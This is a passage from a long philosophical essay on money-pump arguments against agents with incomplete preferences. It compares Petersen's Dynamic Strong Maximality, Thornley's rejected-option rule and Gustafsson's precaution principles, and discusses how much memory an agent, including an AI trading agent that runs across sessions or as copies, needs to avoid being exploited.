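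The first result, Proposition 1, concerns agents that don't look ahead. If such an agent is Suzumura consistent and applies strong maximality to each choice, no forcing pump works on it under certainty. In a forcing pump, the agent would have to strictly prefer each new option to the one it held, yet end with something it likes less than what it started with. Those strict preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency forbids. Gustafsson's longer pump isn't a counterexample, because it is forcing only if one accepts his premise that lost options no longer count. A short-sighted agent can still lose to a non-forcing pump, as the egg and album agent may in both two-trade pumps.

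At each node, a naive chooser surveys the plans still open to it, picks one it finds acceptable and takes the first step. It then chooses afresh at the next node. Naive choosers have a bad reputation because they may keep changing their minds, but Petersen proves in Proposition 2 that under certainty this does no harm if they use DSM. A plan that is still open at a later node is acceptable there if and only if it was acceptable at the start. The agent can therefore reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others.

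Suppose the agent starts on an acceptable plan. As it moves through the tree, it loses alternatives. Losing them can't make its plan unacceptable, but it can make other plans acceptable, as when egg+$9 becomes acceptable at node 2 because egg+$10 is no longer available. Condition (b) rules out these newly acceptable plans because the original plan is still available and was acceptable earlier. Petersen calls the result unsurprising under certainty.

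Proposition 3 extends it to trees with chance events, under three assumptions:

- The agent values a plan by averaging over what the plan would lead to in each possible event, weighted by probability. An agent with several utility functions does this for each of them.
- Its preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree.
- The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after the event.

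The last assumption fails when somebody predicts the agent's behaviour. For example, a dealer might give ten dollars to any customer he expects to hand one dollar back, and his predictions might usually be right. Before meeting him, the agent's best plan is to hand the dollar back, but once it has the ten dollars, keeping all of it looks better. A naive chooser changes its mind whether or not its preferences are complete, so needing this assumption doesn't count against incomplete preferences in particular.

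Even within these assumptions, the result guarantees less than one might expect. It ensures that the agent never follows a plan that another available plan dominated at the start, but it judges plans as lotteries and ignores how they turn out. Suppose that in the souring pump there is a 99 per cent chance that the dealer will offer egg+$9 after the first swap. The agent has three plans:

| Plan | First function | Second function |
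|---|---|---|
| Keep egg+$10 | 1,010 | 10 |
| Swap, and refuse egg+$9 if it is offered | 10 | 1,010 |
| Swap, and accept egg+$9 if it is offered | 999.01 | 19.01 |

No plan in the table beats another on both functions, so DSM permits all three. An agent that follows the last plan will almost certainly give up egg+$10 and end with egg+$9. The one per cent chance of keeping the album adds about ten points on the second function, which outweighs the lost dollar. The rejected-option rule, without Thornley's exception for resolved uncertainty, would still forbid the agent to take egg+$9, while the Caprice Rule, once extended to lotteries, would permit it.

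However, the agent could do better than the last plan by using a random device at node 1 that has it keep egg+$10 with a probability of 99 per cent and otherwise swap for the album for good. Its chances of getting the egg and the album would be the same as under the last plan, but the egg would always come with an extra dollar, so both functions rank this mixture higher. DSM doesn't make this comparison because Petersen's trees contain a finite number of plans, which need not include random mixtures. If the agent also compared its plans with mixtures of them, it would reject the last plan at node 1, and condition (b) would rule out egg+$9 at node 2.

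### Agents that predict their own choices

A sophisticated agent uses backward induction to consider only plans that it expects to carry out. Preferential gaps and ties are a problem because the agent can't predict what it will do at a node where several options are acceptable. Rabinowicz suggested in 1995 that the agent should split the problem at such a node into parts, one for each choice it might make there. The agent solves each part and then picks its favourite solution.

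Splitting works on both pumps. In the sweetening pump, the agent first assumes that it would keep album+$10 at node 2. Node 1 is then a choice between egg+$10 and album+$10, and both are acceptable. Next it assumes that it would take egg+$11 at node 2, in which case it should swap at node 1. The solutions are therefore egg+$10, album+$10 and egg+$11. In the final comparison, egg+$11 eliminates egg+$10. In the souring pump, assuming that it would take egg+$9 leads the agent to refuse the first swap, so egg+$9 is not a solution under either assumption. The agent has to keep to its chosen plan, because if it solved the problem afresh at node 2 of the souring pump, looking only ahead, egg+$9 would be acceptable.

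Proposition 4 shows that splitting doesn't always work with ordinary strong maximality. Petersen traces the failure to two facts. Backward induction compares only the options at a given node, and two options that are both acceptable in a small set need not both be acceptable in a larger one. To illustrate, suppose the collector still prefers the 1880 canvas to the 1900 one and can't compare the 1880 and 1920 canvases, but now also prefers the 1900 canvas to the 1920 one.

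```
Node 1
  ├─ accept ──> 1920 canvas
  └─ go on ───> Node 2
                  ├─ 1880 canvas
                  └─ 1900 canvas
```

At node 2 the collector would take the 1880 canvas, so he treats node 1 as a choice between the 1920 and 1880 canvases. He can't compare them, so he may accept the 1920 canvas, even though he could have had the 1900 canvas, which he strictly prefers to it. Backward induction discarded the 1900 canvas before he could use it to rule out the 1920 one. DSM avoids this mistake because condition (a) tests each plan against everything available at node 1. The 1900 canvas rules out the 1920 one, the 1880 canvas rules out the 1900 one, and the collector goes on to take the 1880 canvas. According to Proposition 5, under certainty, a Suzumura consistent agent that combines DSM with backward induction and splitting always reaches a strongly maximal outcome.

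The collector gets into trouble only because his preferences are not transitive. If they were, he would prefer the 1880 canvas to the 1920 one and would go on at node 1. More generally, when an agent's weak preferences are transitive, strong maximality eliminates an option only if the agent strictly prefers another to it. In a finite tree, every dominated option is then worse than some undominated option. Backward induction never eliminates that undominated option, so it remains in the final comparison and eliminates the dominated one. The egg and album agent therefore doesn't need DSM to form a good plan by this method, but it still needs a reason to keep to the plan at node 2.

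Petersen returned to the subject in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which he lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. Its abstract on PhilPeople starts from a possible conflict between Aumann's doubts about Completeness and the common view that rational agents choose consistently over time. The paper aims to characterise the most permissive preference-based choice rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive, which is more ambitious than showing that one particular rule is enough.

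Proposition 6 covers sophisticated choosers under uncertainty and drops the assumption that plans don't affect the probabilities of earlier events. It still assumes stable preferences and the averaging of results. An agent that uses DSM with backward induction then finds a plan acceptable before an event exactly when it finds the rest of the plan acceptable afterwards. When the agent meets the dealer who predicts his customers, it knows that it would keep all ten dollars, so it doesn't count on handing one back. The dealer will probably give it nothing, but an agent with complete preferences that reasoned the same way would also do badly. Petersen shows that the agent carries out the best of the plans it would actually stick to, and that gaps in its preferences don't prevent this.

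All these results assume that the agent knows the structure of the tree, even if it doesn't know how chance events will turn out. Petersen deals separately with options the agent never considered.

### Agents that keep to their first plan

Resolute choosers pick a plan at the start and carry it out, even if they would later prefer to do something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced this approach in 1990. Petersen treats these agents as the easy case and doesn't write out a proof. An agent that chooses an undominated plan and follows it through can't follow a dominated one. A resolute agent facing the dealer who predicts his customers hands back the dollar and usually comes away with nine dollars.

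An agent may not be able to be resolute. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* assumes that it can, but *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats this as the fundamental problem with McClennen's proposal. The 2013 paper models a decision maker as a series of selves, one at each node, each of which cares only about what can still happen. The selves have to cooperate to keep to the original plan. They can do this by committing themselves to rule out certain choices, or by following the recommendations of earlier selves up to a point.

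This is a serious problem when an agent has to act against its present preferences, as it does when it returns the dealer's dollar, but much less serious in the egg and album pumps. The agent that planned to keep album+$10 doesn't prefer egg+$9 when the offer comes, so it sacrifices nothing by keeping to its plan. The same is true in every tree without chance events if the agent starts with a strongly maximal plan, because nothing it can still reach is better than what the plan will give it.

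## What the agent has to remember

Two agents each hold album+$10, and a dealer offers each of them egg+$9 in exchange. One agent got its album by giving up egg+$10, so the rejected-option rule requires it to refuse. The other inherited its album and has never had the chance to get an egg, so it may accept. The agents have the same preferences, holding and offer, and differ only in their past.

An agent that looks only at its holding and the offer has to treat these two cases alike. If it is willing to accept in both, an exploiter can pump it. If it refuses in both, it avoids the pump but also turns down an egg that the rule would let it take. So an agent needs some knowledge of its past to follow the rejected-option rule.

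The agent's past affects its choices but not its preferences. According to the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings*, money-pump arguments assume that an agent's past trades don't influence what it now prefers to trade. The egg and album agent satisfies that assumption. After giving up egg+$10, it still has no preference between album+$10 and egg+$9, but it declines egg+$9 anyway. Gustafsson denies that a lost option can rationally affect a choice in this way. Bales and colleagues are more open to it, and suggest in a note that agents might avoid money pumps by considering their past decisions. They cite Mandler's discussion in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005).

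### How small the record can be

The agent's list grows with every offer, but most of the entries are redundant. Suppose the agent has turned down egg+$10 and egg+$8. By transitivity, anything worse than egg+$8 is also worse than egg+$10, so the agent can delete egg+$8. In general, it needs to keep only the rejected options that are not worse than any other rejected option. In the example, this leaves at most one entry per object, with the most cash the agent has turned down alongside that object. The five-offer run ended with four entries on the list, and the agent could have cut them to egg+$10 and album+$11.

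As long as the agent can always keep what it holds, it can remember even less. Suppose it holds the egg. Its entry for the egg is never better than its holding, so it already prefers its own egg to any egg the entry would rule out. If it later trades its egg away, that egg replaces the entry. The agent therefore needs to remember only its current holding and one number, the most cash it has turned down with the other object. With three objects it needs two numbers, and with four it needs three.

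The agent can't follow the rule exactly without that number. Suppose two agents both hold album+$10. The best egg offer the first has turned down is egg+$10, and the best the second has turned down is egg+$8. If someone offers them egg+$9, the first must refuse and the second may accept. An agent that couldn't tell $10 from $8 would get one of these cases wrong.

An agent with a poor memory can stay safe by rounding up the sum it turned down. If it remembers only that the sum was under $20, it can act as if it had turned down egg+$20. It will then refuse some eggs that it could safely have taken, but it doesn't prefer any of them to its album. Rounding down is dangerous because the agent may accept an egg worse than the one it gave up. An agent that rounds up without limit never swaps one object for the other.

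The agent needs no record of trades between options it is indifferent between. If it gives up X for something exactly as good, anything worse than X is also worse than what it now holds, so its preferences alone make it refuse. *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler 2009) uses this difference to define the two attitudes. An agent can make any sequence of trades between options it is indifferent between without ending up with something worse, but trades across a preferential gap can leave it worse off.

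One entry per object is enough because the agent can rank all eggs against one another and all albums against one another. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls a set of prospects a comparability class if the agent can compare any two prospects inside it but can't compare any of them with a prospect outside it. The egg and the album form separate classes only while the sums of money are small. An agent whose prospects divide into comparability classes needs to remember at most the best rejected option in each class, because anything worse than another rejected option in that class is also worse than the best one.

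Many preferences don't divide up so neatly. Suppose an agent judges jobs by salary and annual leave, and prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. It turns down three jobs:

- $50,000 with 40 days of leave
- $60,000 with 30 days
- $70,000 with 20 days

None of these is better than another, and each rules out jobs that the others don't. Only the middle one, for example, rules out $58,000 with 28 days. The agent therefore has to keep all three entries, and further rejections of the same kind would lengthen the list. The memory the defence requires depends on how many rejected options the agent can't rank against one another, which may be far fewer than the offers it has received, or just as many.

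### Working out the past from a decision tree

An agent that knows the decision tree and its position in it doesn't need a stored record to work out every option it has passed up, because only one path leads from the start to each node. In the two-trade pump, the agent knows that it starts with egg+$10 and can reach node 2 only by swapping. If it is at node 2, it can infer that it gave up egg+$10. DSM relies on this kind of inference, because its second condition compares the plans that were acceptable at earlier nodes.

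In the classic money pumps, the agent already has much of the information it needs. Gustafsson describes a money-pump argument as one in which agents lose even though they knew in advance the decision problem they faced. Such an agent knows the whole decision tree, so it only needs to keep track of where it is in the tree.

But the agent may need memory to know where it is in the decision tree. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it starts with egg+$10 or album+$10. If it starts with the egg, it can swap for album+$10, and does half the time. Whenever it holds album+$10, someone then offers it egg+$9. An agent that knows this tree but has forgotten how it began can't tell whether it gave up an egg. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting imperfect recall. Half of all runs start with the album and a quarter reach it by a swap, so an agent holding the album has a one-in-three chance of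 having given up egg+$10. To be sure of avoiding the dominated outcome, the agent must refuse egg+$9 every time, even though the rule would have let it accept in two-thirds of cases.

A position in a tree can also take more space to store than the record it replaces. After the agent has accepted or refused each of 100 offers, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, so storing the exact one takes 100 yes-or-no answers. After the same offers, the egg and album agent needs to store only its holding and one number.

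An agent that doesn't know the tree can't use it to infer its earlier options, so it needs a stored record of them. Petersen's Global-DSM extends DSM to agents that discover new branches as they go. He summarizes the rule as "never pick something if you knew that you could've had something better before". An agent can apply it only if it remembers which options it knew it could have, because a new tree doesn't include them.

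### Storing a plan or a tie-break

A resolute agent has to store its plan and its place in the plan, but it needs no list of rejected options. In the two-trade pump, the plan "swap once, then refuse" is enough. An agent that forgets its plan halfway is as badly off as one that forgets its list of rejected options. A plan also covers only the offers the agent foresaw. If the dealer unexpectedly offers egg+$9, a plan that consists only of "swap once" gives no guidance, and the agent has no record of egg+$10 that would rule the offer out.

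A plan can be very short if the agent makes one general decision. The egg and album agent could toss a coin at the start to choose one of its two utility functions, store only the result, and always follow that function. It could then handle unforeseen offers too, because the function ranks everything. Wentworth made a related criticism of plans in a reply to Petersen. On his reading of DSM, the agent picks one of several permissible plans at the outset and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. That description is correct for an agent that permanently adopts one utility function.

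The designer of an agent could replace the coin toss with a fixed tie-break, such as "when you have no preference, take the egg". The agent then needs no memory of past trades. Offered album+$10 for its egg+$10, it refuses. If it starts with album+$10, it accepts egg+$9 and then refuses every album offered in return. But an observer who saw only its choices would conclude that it prefers eggs to albums, and adding a dollar to the album would not change what it does. The agent avoids the money pump by acting as if its preferences had no gap, so a designer who wanted the gap for the behaviour it produces would lose that behaviour.

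Not every fixed tie-break is safe. The rule "when you have no preference, accept the offer" also takes no memory, but an agent that follows it makes both swaps in the original pump and loses a dollar every time. A safe tie-break has to produce a single consistent ranking that agrees with all the agent's strict preferences. Petersen takes the condition for such a ranking to exist from work by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, who showed that an agent's preferences have a complete and transitive extension exactly when they are Suzumura consistent. The egg and album agent's preferences meet this condition.

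### Swapping only for something better

An agent that follows Wentworth's policy of trading only for something strictly better needs to remember only what it currently holds. Each trade gets it something it likes more, so by transitivity it prefers its current holding to everything it has traded away. Economists call this policy status quo maintenance, and they developed it well before Wentworth proposed it for AI agents.

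Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper first circulated in 1986, builds a theory of choice on this policy. In his theory, people who can't put exact probabilities on events have a set of probability distributions instead. They prefer one gamble to another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Someone who puts the chance of rain anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent has no preference between an even-money bet on rain and no bet. The same goes for a bet against rain. Bewley's inertia assumption is that such a person stays with the status quo, and so takes neither bet. He argues that this blocks money pumps, which he considers the usual objection to incomplete preferences.

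Bewley doesn't claim that rationality requires inertia. A person could just as rationally choose a course of action that they can't compare with their present one, he writes, and inertia is an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality. He also finds it hard to say what the status quo is for someone who plans ahead, and offers three answers:

- New alternatives are those to which the person had given zero probability. The status quo is what the person was planning before they appeared.
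- The person foresees the new alternatives and chooses a lifetime plan that uses them only if every plan that doesn't would be dominated.
- The person makes rough plans as they go and abandons them only when they judge this necessary for an improvement.

In each case the status quo is a plan and not just a possession, so Bewley's decision maker may have to remember more than what they own. The version with foreseen alternatives has the advantage of letting the agent make both swaps in the single-sweetening pump, if the two swaps count together as the new alternative. This is because every plan that makes no swaps ends with egg+$10, which egg+$11 dominates. But Bewley also assumes that choices among new alternatives don't interact with other choices, so he may not have meant this version to cover offers that depend on one another.

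The economist Michael Mandler uses the same policy to explain why people often demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Behavioural economists usually explain this by letting a person's preferences change with what the person owns. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objects that this treats the same person with different possessions as several agents, so one can no longer judge whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. He proposes that the preferences stay the same but are incomplete. On this account, people have no reason to stop favouring the status quo, because favouring it serves their interests.

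The two utility functions from the example produce this pattern. An agent that holds the album strictly prefers an egg only if the egg comes with at least $1,000 more, because the function that favours the album must also approve the swap. An agent that holds the egg wants at least $1,000 more to take the album. The two agents have identical preferences, but neither would pay a cent for the other's object. Mandler (2025) argues in *The Rationality of Choice* that such behaviour is a consequence of rationality rather than a violation of it.

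In the *Introduction* to the same book, Mandler makes a stronger claim. He writes that an agent that refuses swaps between options it can't rank, but accepts every offer it strictly prefers, will never end with something worse than it could have reached by another trading strategy. This is true when the agent gets the same offers whatever it does. Suppose it had turned down an offer better than its final holding. Because it only trades for things it prefers, its final holding was at least as good as what it held at the time. The offer was therefore better than what it held, and it would have accepted.

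The claim fails when later offers depend on earlier trades, as they do in the single-sweetening pump, where such an agent is never offered egg+$11. So Mandler's policy needs less memory than the rejected-option rule, but an agent that follows it can miss a gain it could have foreseen.

The policy also lets the agent's starting position largely determine which object it ends up with, since an agent that starts with the egg will keep an egg until someone offers a very large premium. An agent that starts with nothing and has to choose between an egg and an album has no status quo to keep.

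The table compares what the agent has to remember under each policy and where it can end up in the two pumps. The agents that use a plan or a tie-break know the offers in advance and look ahead.

| Policy | Stored besides the current holding | Possible results, souring pump | Possible results, sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at each gap | nothing | egg+$10, album+$10, egg+$9 | egg+$10, album+$10, egg+$11 |
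| Rejected-option rule alone | best rejected offer of the other object | egg+$10, album+$10 | egg+$10, album+$10, egg+$11 |
| Undominated plan, kept to | the plan and one's place in it | egg+$10, album+$10 | album+$10, egg+$11 |
| Always favour the egg | nothing | egg+$10 | egg+$11 |
| Swap only for something better | nothing | egg+$10 | egg+$10 |

### What forgetting costs

An invented example with a longer series of offers shows how much the record is worth. An agent starts with egg+$100. In each of 100 sessions, someone offers to exchange its object for the other one for a $1 fee. The agent has a preferential gap at every offer, because even the total fees are too small to settle the choice, and it tosses a fair coin whenever it is free to choose.

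Without memory, the agent accepts in half of the sessions and pays $50 on average. The chance that it pays between $40 and $60 is about 96 per cent. About half the time it ends with the egg it started with, because it has paid for an even number of swaps.

With the rejected-option rule, the agent pays for at most one swap. After it exchanges egg+$100 for album+$99, every later offer is egg+$98, which it refuses because egg+$98 is worse than the egg+$100 it gave up. It will almost certainly make that one swap eventually, so its expected loss is $1. It ends with album+$99, which is not worse than anything it could have had.

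Partial memory gives results between those of full memory and no memory. Suppose the agent follows the rule but its list is erased every m sessions. Each time this happens, it may pay for one more swap. Its expected total loss over 100 sessions is (100/m) × (1 − 1/2ᵐ) dollars.

| Sessions before each loss of the list | Expected total loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 |
| 2 | $37.50 |
| 5 | $19.38 |
| 10 | $9.99 |
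| 25 | $4.00 |
| 100 | $1.00 |

An agent that remembers only its most recent sessions has a similar problem. Suppose it remembers what it turned down in the last ten. After it swaps the egg for the album and refuses ten offers in a row, it forgets the egg it gave up and remembers only the cheaper eggs it refused. The next offer is exactly as good as those, so the rule lets the agent accept it. The agent tosses its coin again and accepts after two offers on average. It therefore pays a dollar about every twelve sessions for as long as the offers continue. If it stored one number instead of ten full sessions, it would pay only once.

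### AI agents that start blank or run as copies

A language model doesn't normally learn from its conversations as it has them. A new session begins with the trained model and whatever text the user or the surrounding software gives it. If that text leaves out earlier trades, an AI agent trading on someone's behalf is in the same position as the agent that pays $50, and it may lose money across sessions even if it reasons well within each one. Long sessions carry the same risk if the software drops or condenses older text to make room.

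Developers can give such an agent notes that persist between sessions, but ordinary notes may leave out information the agent needs to apply the rule. "The customer now owns the album and has $99" is accurate and useful, but it omits egg+$100. A full record of past transactions is better because it lets the agent see everything it has traded away. By applying the rule to those holdings, the agent can make sure it never ends up with something worse than it once had.

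A transaction statement still omits the offers that the agent refused. Suppose the agent holds egg+$10 and refuses album+$11. In a later session it accepts album+$10, since nothing in the statement counts against it. It has ended with a dominated outcome, although no one has taken any money from it. To follow the rule fully, the agent needs a record of its refusals as well. For each option that it has to remember, the record should contain:

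- The whole prospect, with its price and conditions. "Turned down an egg" is not enough to tell egg+$9 from egg+$11.
- The person or account the agent was acting for. An option that it turned down for one customer has no bearing on what it may accept for another.
- What the agent knew at the time, so that it can tell whether later information has made the entry obsolete.
- How the option was lost, since only what the agent gave up by choice counts.

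Storing the options themselves is safer than storing a conclusion such as "refuse any egg under $10". If developers later change the agent's preferences, the old conclusion may no longer follow, but the agent can compare the stored options again.

The agent also has to be able to trust the record. Anyone who can delete the entry for egg+$100 can restart the pump. A false entry for an object the agent doesn't hold does less damage. It can make the agent refuse swaps about which it had no preference, but not offers of something the agent strictly prefers to its holding. By transitivity, an entry that ruled out such an offer would also rule out the holding, so the agent would fall back on its preferences and accept the offer.

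Copies of the agent that run at the same time can cause a joint loss even if each remembers everything it has done. Suppose an owner has egg+$10 in one account and album+$10 in another, with a separate copy managing each. One copy swaps egg+$10 for album+$9, and the other swaps album+$10 for egg+$9. Each swap is across a preferential gap, and neither copy has accepted anything worse than an option it turned down itself. Together, the swaps leave the owner with one egg and one album, as before, but two dollars less.

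A shared record can prevent this if it covers everything the owner has. The owner began with an egg, an album and $20. After one copy's swap, the owner has two albums and $19, and the record should show that the copies gave up the original combination. The other copy can then see that its own swap would leave the owner with an egg, an album and $18, which is worse than the original combination. It couldn't see this from a separate list for each account. But the number of entries may grow quickly, because an owner with many different possessions has many combinations that can't be ranked against one another.

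The software also has to let only one copy at a time check the record, decide, and write down what it has turned down. If both copies read the record before either has written to it, each will find nothing against its swap. Copies that have to trade faster than this allows could instead accept only strict improvements. If the total value of the owner's accounts is the sum of their separate values on each utility function, a trade that is better on its own also improves the total, whatever the other copies do, so the copies need no shared record. But they would miss every gain that begins with a swap they don't prefer.

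## The objection that a rejected option should no longer matter

An agent that follows the rejected-option rule may refuse an offer because of something it gave up and can no longer get back. Gustafsson thinks a lost option shouldn't affect its choice, so an agent at node 2 of the two-trade pump should choose between album+$10 and egg+$9 as though egg+$10 had never been available. The agent has no preference between the two, so on his view taking egg+$9 isn't irrational, and the mistake must be the first swap.

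### The lost egg as a sunk cost

This view relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether it is rational to choose an option at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from that node. Gustafsson assumes the principle through most of his book and defends it in a late chapter.

He compares egg+$10 at node 2 to a sunk cost. Someone who has paid for a cinema ticket and finds the film dull should consider only whether they would rather stay or leave, because the money is gone either way. Egg+$10 is also gone whether the agent keeps the album or takes egg+$9.

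One could still object to the swap at node 2 by forward induction, in which an agent assumes that its earlier choices were rational. If giving up egg+$10 was rational, the agent can't have been aiming for egg+$9, so it should keep the album. Gustafsson replies that the agent at node 2 has no reason to care whether its choice at node 1 was rational.

He also considers what the agent would regret. If it had refused at node 2, it would have album+$10, which it doesn't prefer to egg+$9. If it had refused at node 1, it would have egg+$10, which it does prefer. So it should regret the swap at node 1. That is correct in this case, but the agent would have nothing to regret if it had made the same swap and then kept the album. Refusing either swap prevents the loss, so he needs more premises to show that the swap at node 1 is always the mistake.

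### Four premises for a duty of caution

Gustafsson's conclusion, which he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, applies when an agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and X⁻, a version of X that the agent likes less. If the agent knows the whole decision problem and doesn't prefer Y to X⁻, it must take X. In the two-trade pump, X is egg+$10, X⁻ is egg+$9 and Y is album+$10, so the agent must refuse the first swap.

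He derives this from four premises:

- **Irrationality of Single Sourings.** Going on and then taking X⁻ is an irrational sequence of choices, because the agent knew it could have X.
- **Rational Decomposition.** If an agent makes an irrational sequence of choices, and its beliefs and preferences are not irrational, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- **Decision-Tree Separability.** Options that the agent can no longer reach don't affect whether a choice is rational.
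- **Future-Choice Independence.** Whether a choice, belief or preference is rational now doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. It may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

Suppose that the agent makes the first swap, and that its beliefs and preferences are not irrational. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the agent also made the second swap, the two swaps together would be irrational, by the Irrationality of Single Sourings.
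2. Its beliefs and preferences would still not be irrational, by Future-Choice Independence. So one of the swaps would be irrational, by Rational Decomposition.
3. The swap at node 2 would not be irrational, by Decision-Tree Separability, since the agent doesn't prefer album+$10 to egg+$9.
4. The swap at node 1 would therefore be irrational.
5. By Future-Choice Independence, the swap at node 1 is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the album.

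The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up a premise. Thornley's defence puts the error at node 2, which means giving up Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson himself gave up Future-Choice Independence in 2016, arguing that the swap at node 1 is irrational only if the agent later takes egg+$9. He now considers that view implausible.

Rabinowicz gives up Rational Decomposition. In reply to the charge that his example needs a short-sighted agent, he suggests an agent that is wrongly confident that it will keep the album. Such an agent has a good reason for each swap. Gustafsson replied to the original example that a ban on the whole sequence can't guide any single choice, and he thinks this reply applies here too.

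### How caution goes beyond the agent's preferences

A commenter on Thornley's essay objected to a natural defence of the duty of caution, which is that the first swap carries a risk and offers nothing in return. The commenter said this treats a preferential gap as if it were indifference. Someone who can't rank apples and bananas need not prefer a banana to a gamble between an apple and a slightly worse banana.

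The two utility functions from the egg and album example support the objection. If the agent would toss a fair coin at node 2, the first swap gives it an even chance of album+$10 or egg+$9, which is worth 509.5 on each function. Keeping egg+$10 is worth 1,010 on the function that favours the egg and 10 on the other, so the agent prefers neither swapping nor keeping the egg. It would prefer to keep the egg only if its chance of keeping the album at node 2 were no more than 1 in 1,001.

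Gustafsson's Minimal Unidimensional Precaution and Thornley's rejected-option rule each forbid a swap that the agent doesn't disprefer. The first restricts the agent at node 1 and the second at node 2. In this pump, either would prevent the loss without making the agent act against a strict preference.

Gustafsson also proposes a more general principle, precautionary backward induction, and calls the argument for it slightly less conclusive. To apply it, the agent lists the results each option could lead to if no later choice is irrational. Choosing X over Y is irrational if some result of X is worse than some result of Y, and no result of Y is worse than any result of X.

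Because this principle uses only the overall ranking of results, it can lead to bad choices. Francis and Gustafsson criticise other principles for a similar fault in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). They imagine a choice between a job with $160,000 and 35 days of leave, and a gamble with an even chance of a job with $100,000 and 55 days or one with $200,000 and 5 days. Someone might not prefer the first job to either of the jobs in the gamble, but still prefer it to the gamble itself, because it offers more money and more leave than the gamble does on average.

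One can adapt their example to test precautionary backward induction. A job seeker can accept $140,000 with 25 days of leave, or go on to a choice between three packages:

- $139,000 with 25 days
- $100,000 with 55 days
- $200,000 with 5 days

She can't rank these three against one another, so it wouldn't be irrational to take any of them. She also has no preference between the original offer and either of the last two. Precautionary backward induction forbids her to go on, because she might end up with $139,000 and 25 days. But if she would pick one of the three at random, going on gives her an average of about $146,000 and 28 days, which is more of both than the original offer, and she may well prefer it.

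Minimal Unidimensional Precaution avoids this problem because it covers only later choices between two options. The money pump requires only this minimal version, so the example undermines the general principle but not the pump.

### The Precaution Money Pump

A cautious agent escapes the two-trade pump by refusing the first swap, but caution doesn't help if every first step leads to a bad option that the agent might take. Suppose the agent must choose between two dealers. One will offer it egg+$9 or album+$10, and the other egg+$10 or album+$9. Whichever dealer it visits, it may take the prospect with $9 when it could have had the same object with $10 from the other dealer. Gustafsson calls this a Dual-Souring Money Pump. He doesn't rely on it, because the exploiter might swap one object for the other and gain nothing.

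Instead he builds a forcing pump, the Precaution Money Pump. In terms of the egg and the album, it looks like this:

```
Node 1: the agent holds egg+$10
  ├─ accept ──> egg+$9
  └─ refuse ──> Node 2
                  ├─ accept ──> egg+$8
                  └─ refuse ──> Node 3
                                  ├─ accept ──> album+$10
                                  └─ refuse ──> Node 4

├─ accept ──> album+$9

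└─ refuse ──> egg+$10
```

The agent can keep egg+$10 by refusing four times. A cautious agent that ignores lost options works backwards from the last node:

1. At node 4, it has no preference between album+$9 and egg+$10, so it might take either.
2. At node 3, it can have album+$10. Refusing might leave it with album+$9, which is worse, and can't bring it anything it prefers to album+$10. Caution requires it to accept.
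3. At node 2, it expects to get album+$10 if it refuses. It has no preference between that and egg+$8, so it might do either.
4. At node 1, it can have egg+$9. Refusing leads to egg+$8, which is worse, or to album+$10, which it doesn't prefer. Caution requires it to accept.

The agent therefore pays a dollar at node 1 to keep an egg it already has. If this is a mistake, it begins at node 3, where the agent expects to take album+$10 and so no longer counts egg+$10 as a possible outcome.

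Backward induction is controversial when it depends on how an agent would behave after acting irrationally. Gustafsson avoids this by assuming only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice. Suppose it could reach all four nodes that way. It might then take either option at node 4, which makes refusing at node 3 irrational, so it can't reach node 4 without an irrational choice after all. Repeating the reasoning for nodes 3 and 2 shows that refusing at node 1 is irrational too.

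He adds that one can extend the decision tree backwards until the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid a long series of such offers. The argument assumes that the gaps in the agent's preferences remain despite the small differences in money along the way.

A less careful agent does better in this tree if it considers each offer by itself, as though it would otherwise keep egg+$10, and tosses a coin when it has no preference. It refuses egg+$9 and egg+$8 and tosses a coin over album+$10. If it refuses album+$10, it tosses again over album+$9. It ends with album+$10 half the time, egg+$10 a quarter of the time, and album+$9 a quarter of the time. Only album+$9 is dominated, so this agent takes a loss a quarter of the time, while the cautious agent always does.

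### The same offers with a memory

From node 4 onwards, an agent that follows the rejected-option rule reasons differently from one that ignores history. It must have turned down album+$10 to reach that node, so it will not take album+$9. The table compares the two agents. Both use precautionary backward induction, but the agent that follows the rule applies it when predicting its later choices.

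| Node | Offer | Ignores lost options | Follows the rejected-option rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | album+$9 | may accept or refuse | must refuse |
| 3 | album+$10 | must accept | may accept or refuse |
| 2 | egg+$8 | may accept or refuse | must refuse |
| 1 | egg+$9 | must accept | must refuse |

Once album+$9 is excluded at node 4, refusing at node 3 leads to egg+$10. The agent has no preference between that and album+$10, so it may choose either. Refusing at node 1 therefore leads to egg+$10 or album+$10. One of these is better than egg+$9 and neither is worse, so the agent refuses and ends with one of them without having paid anything.

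The rule alone doesn't exclude egg+$9 at node 1, because the agent hasn't yet rejected anything. The agent also needs some foresight, either by this kind of backward induction or by comparing whole plans, as under the Caprice Rule. Refusing at all four nodes is an undominated plan, and so is refusing twice and then taking album+$10.

By Gustafsson's standards, the agent that keeps its egg for free has acted irrationally, because it violated Minimal Unidimensional Precaution at node 3. The agent that obeys the principle loses a dollar. Gustafsson can accept this result because he is criticising the agent's preferences and not just its choices. He assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. Here, an agent with incomplete preferences must either violate the principle or pay for what it could have kept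 for free.

But then the case against preferential gaps depends on whether caution really is a requirement of rationality. An agent with such gaps can avoid the loss, and if Decision-Tree Separability is false, it can do so without violating any requirement of rationality.

### Resolute agents and tie-breaking rules

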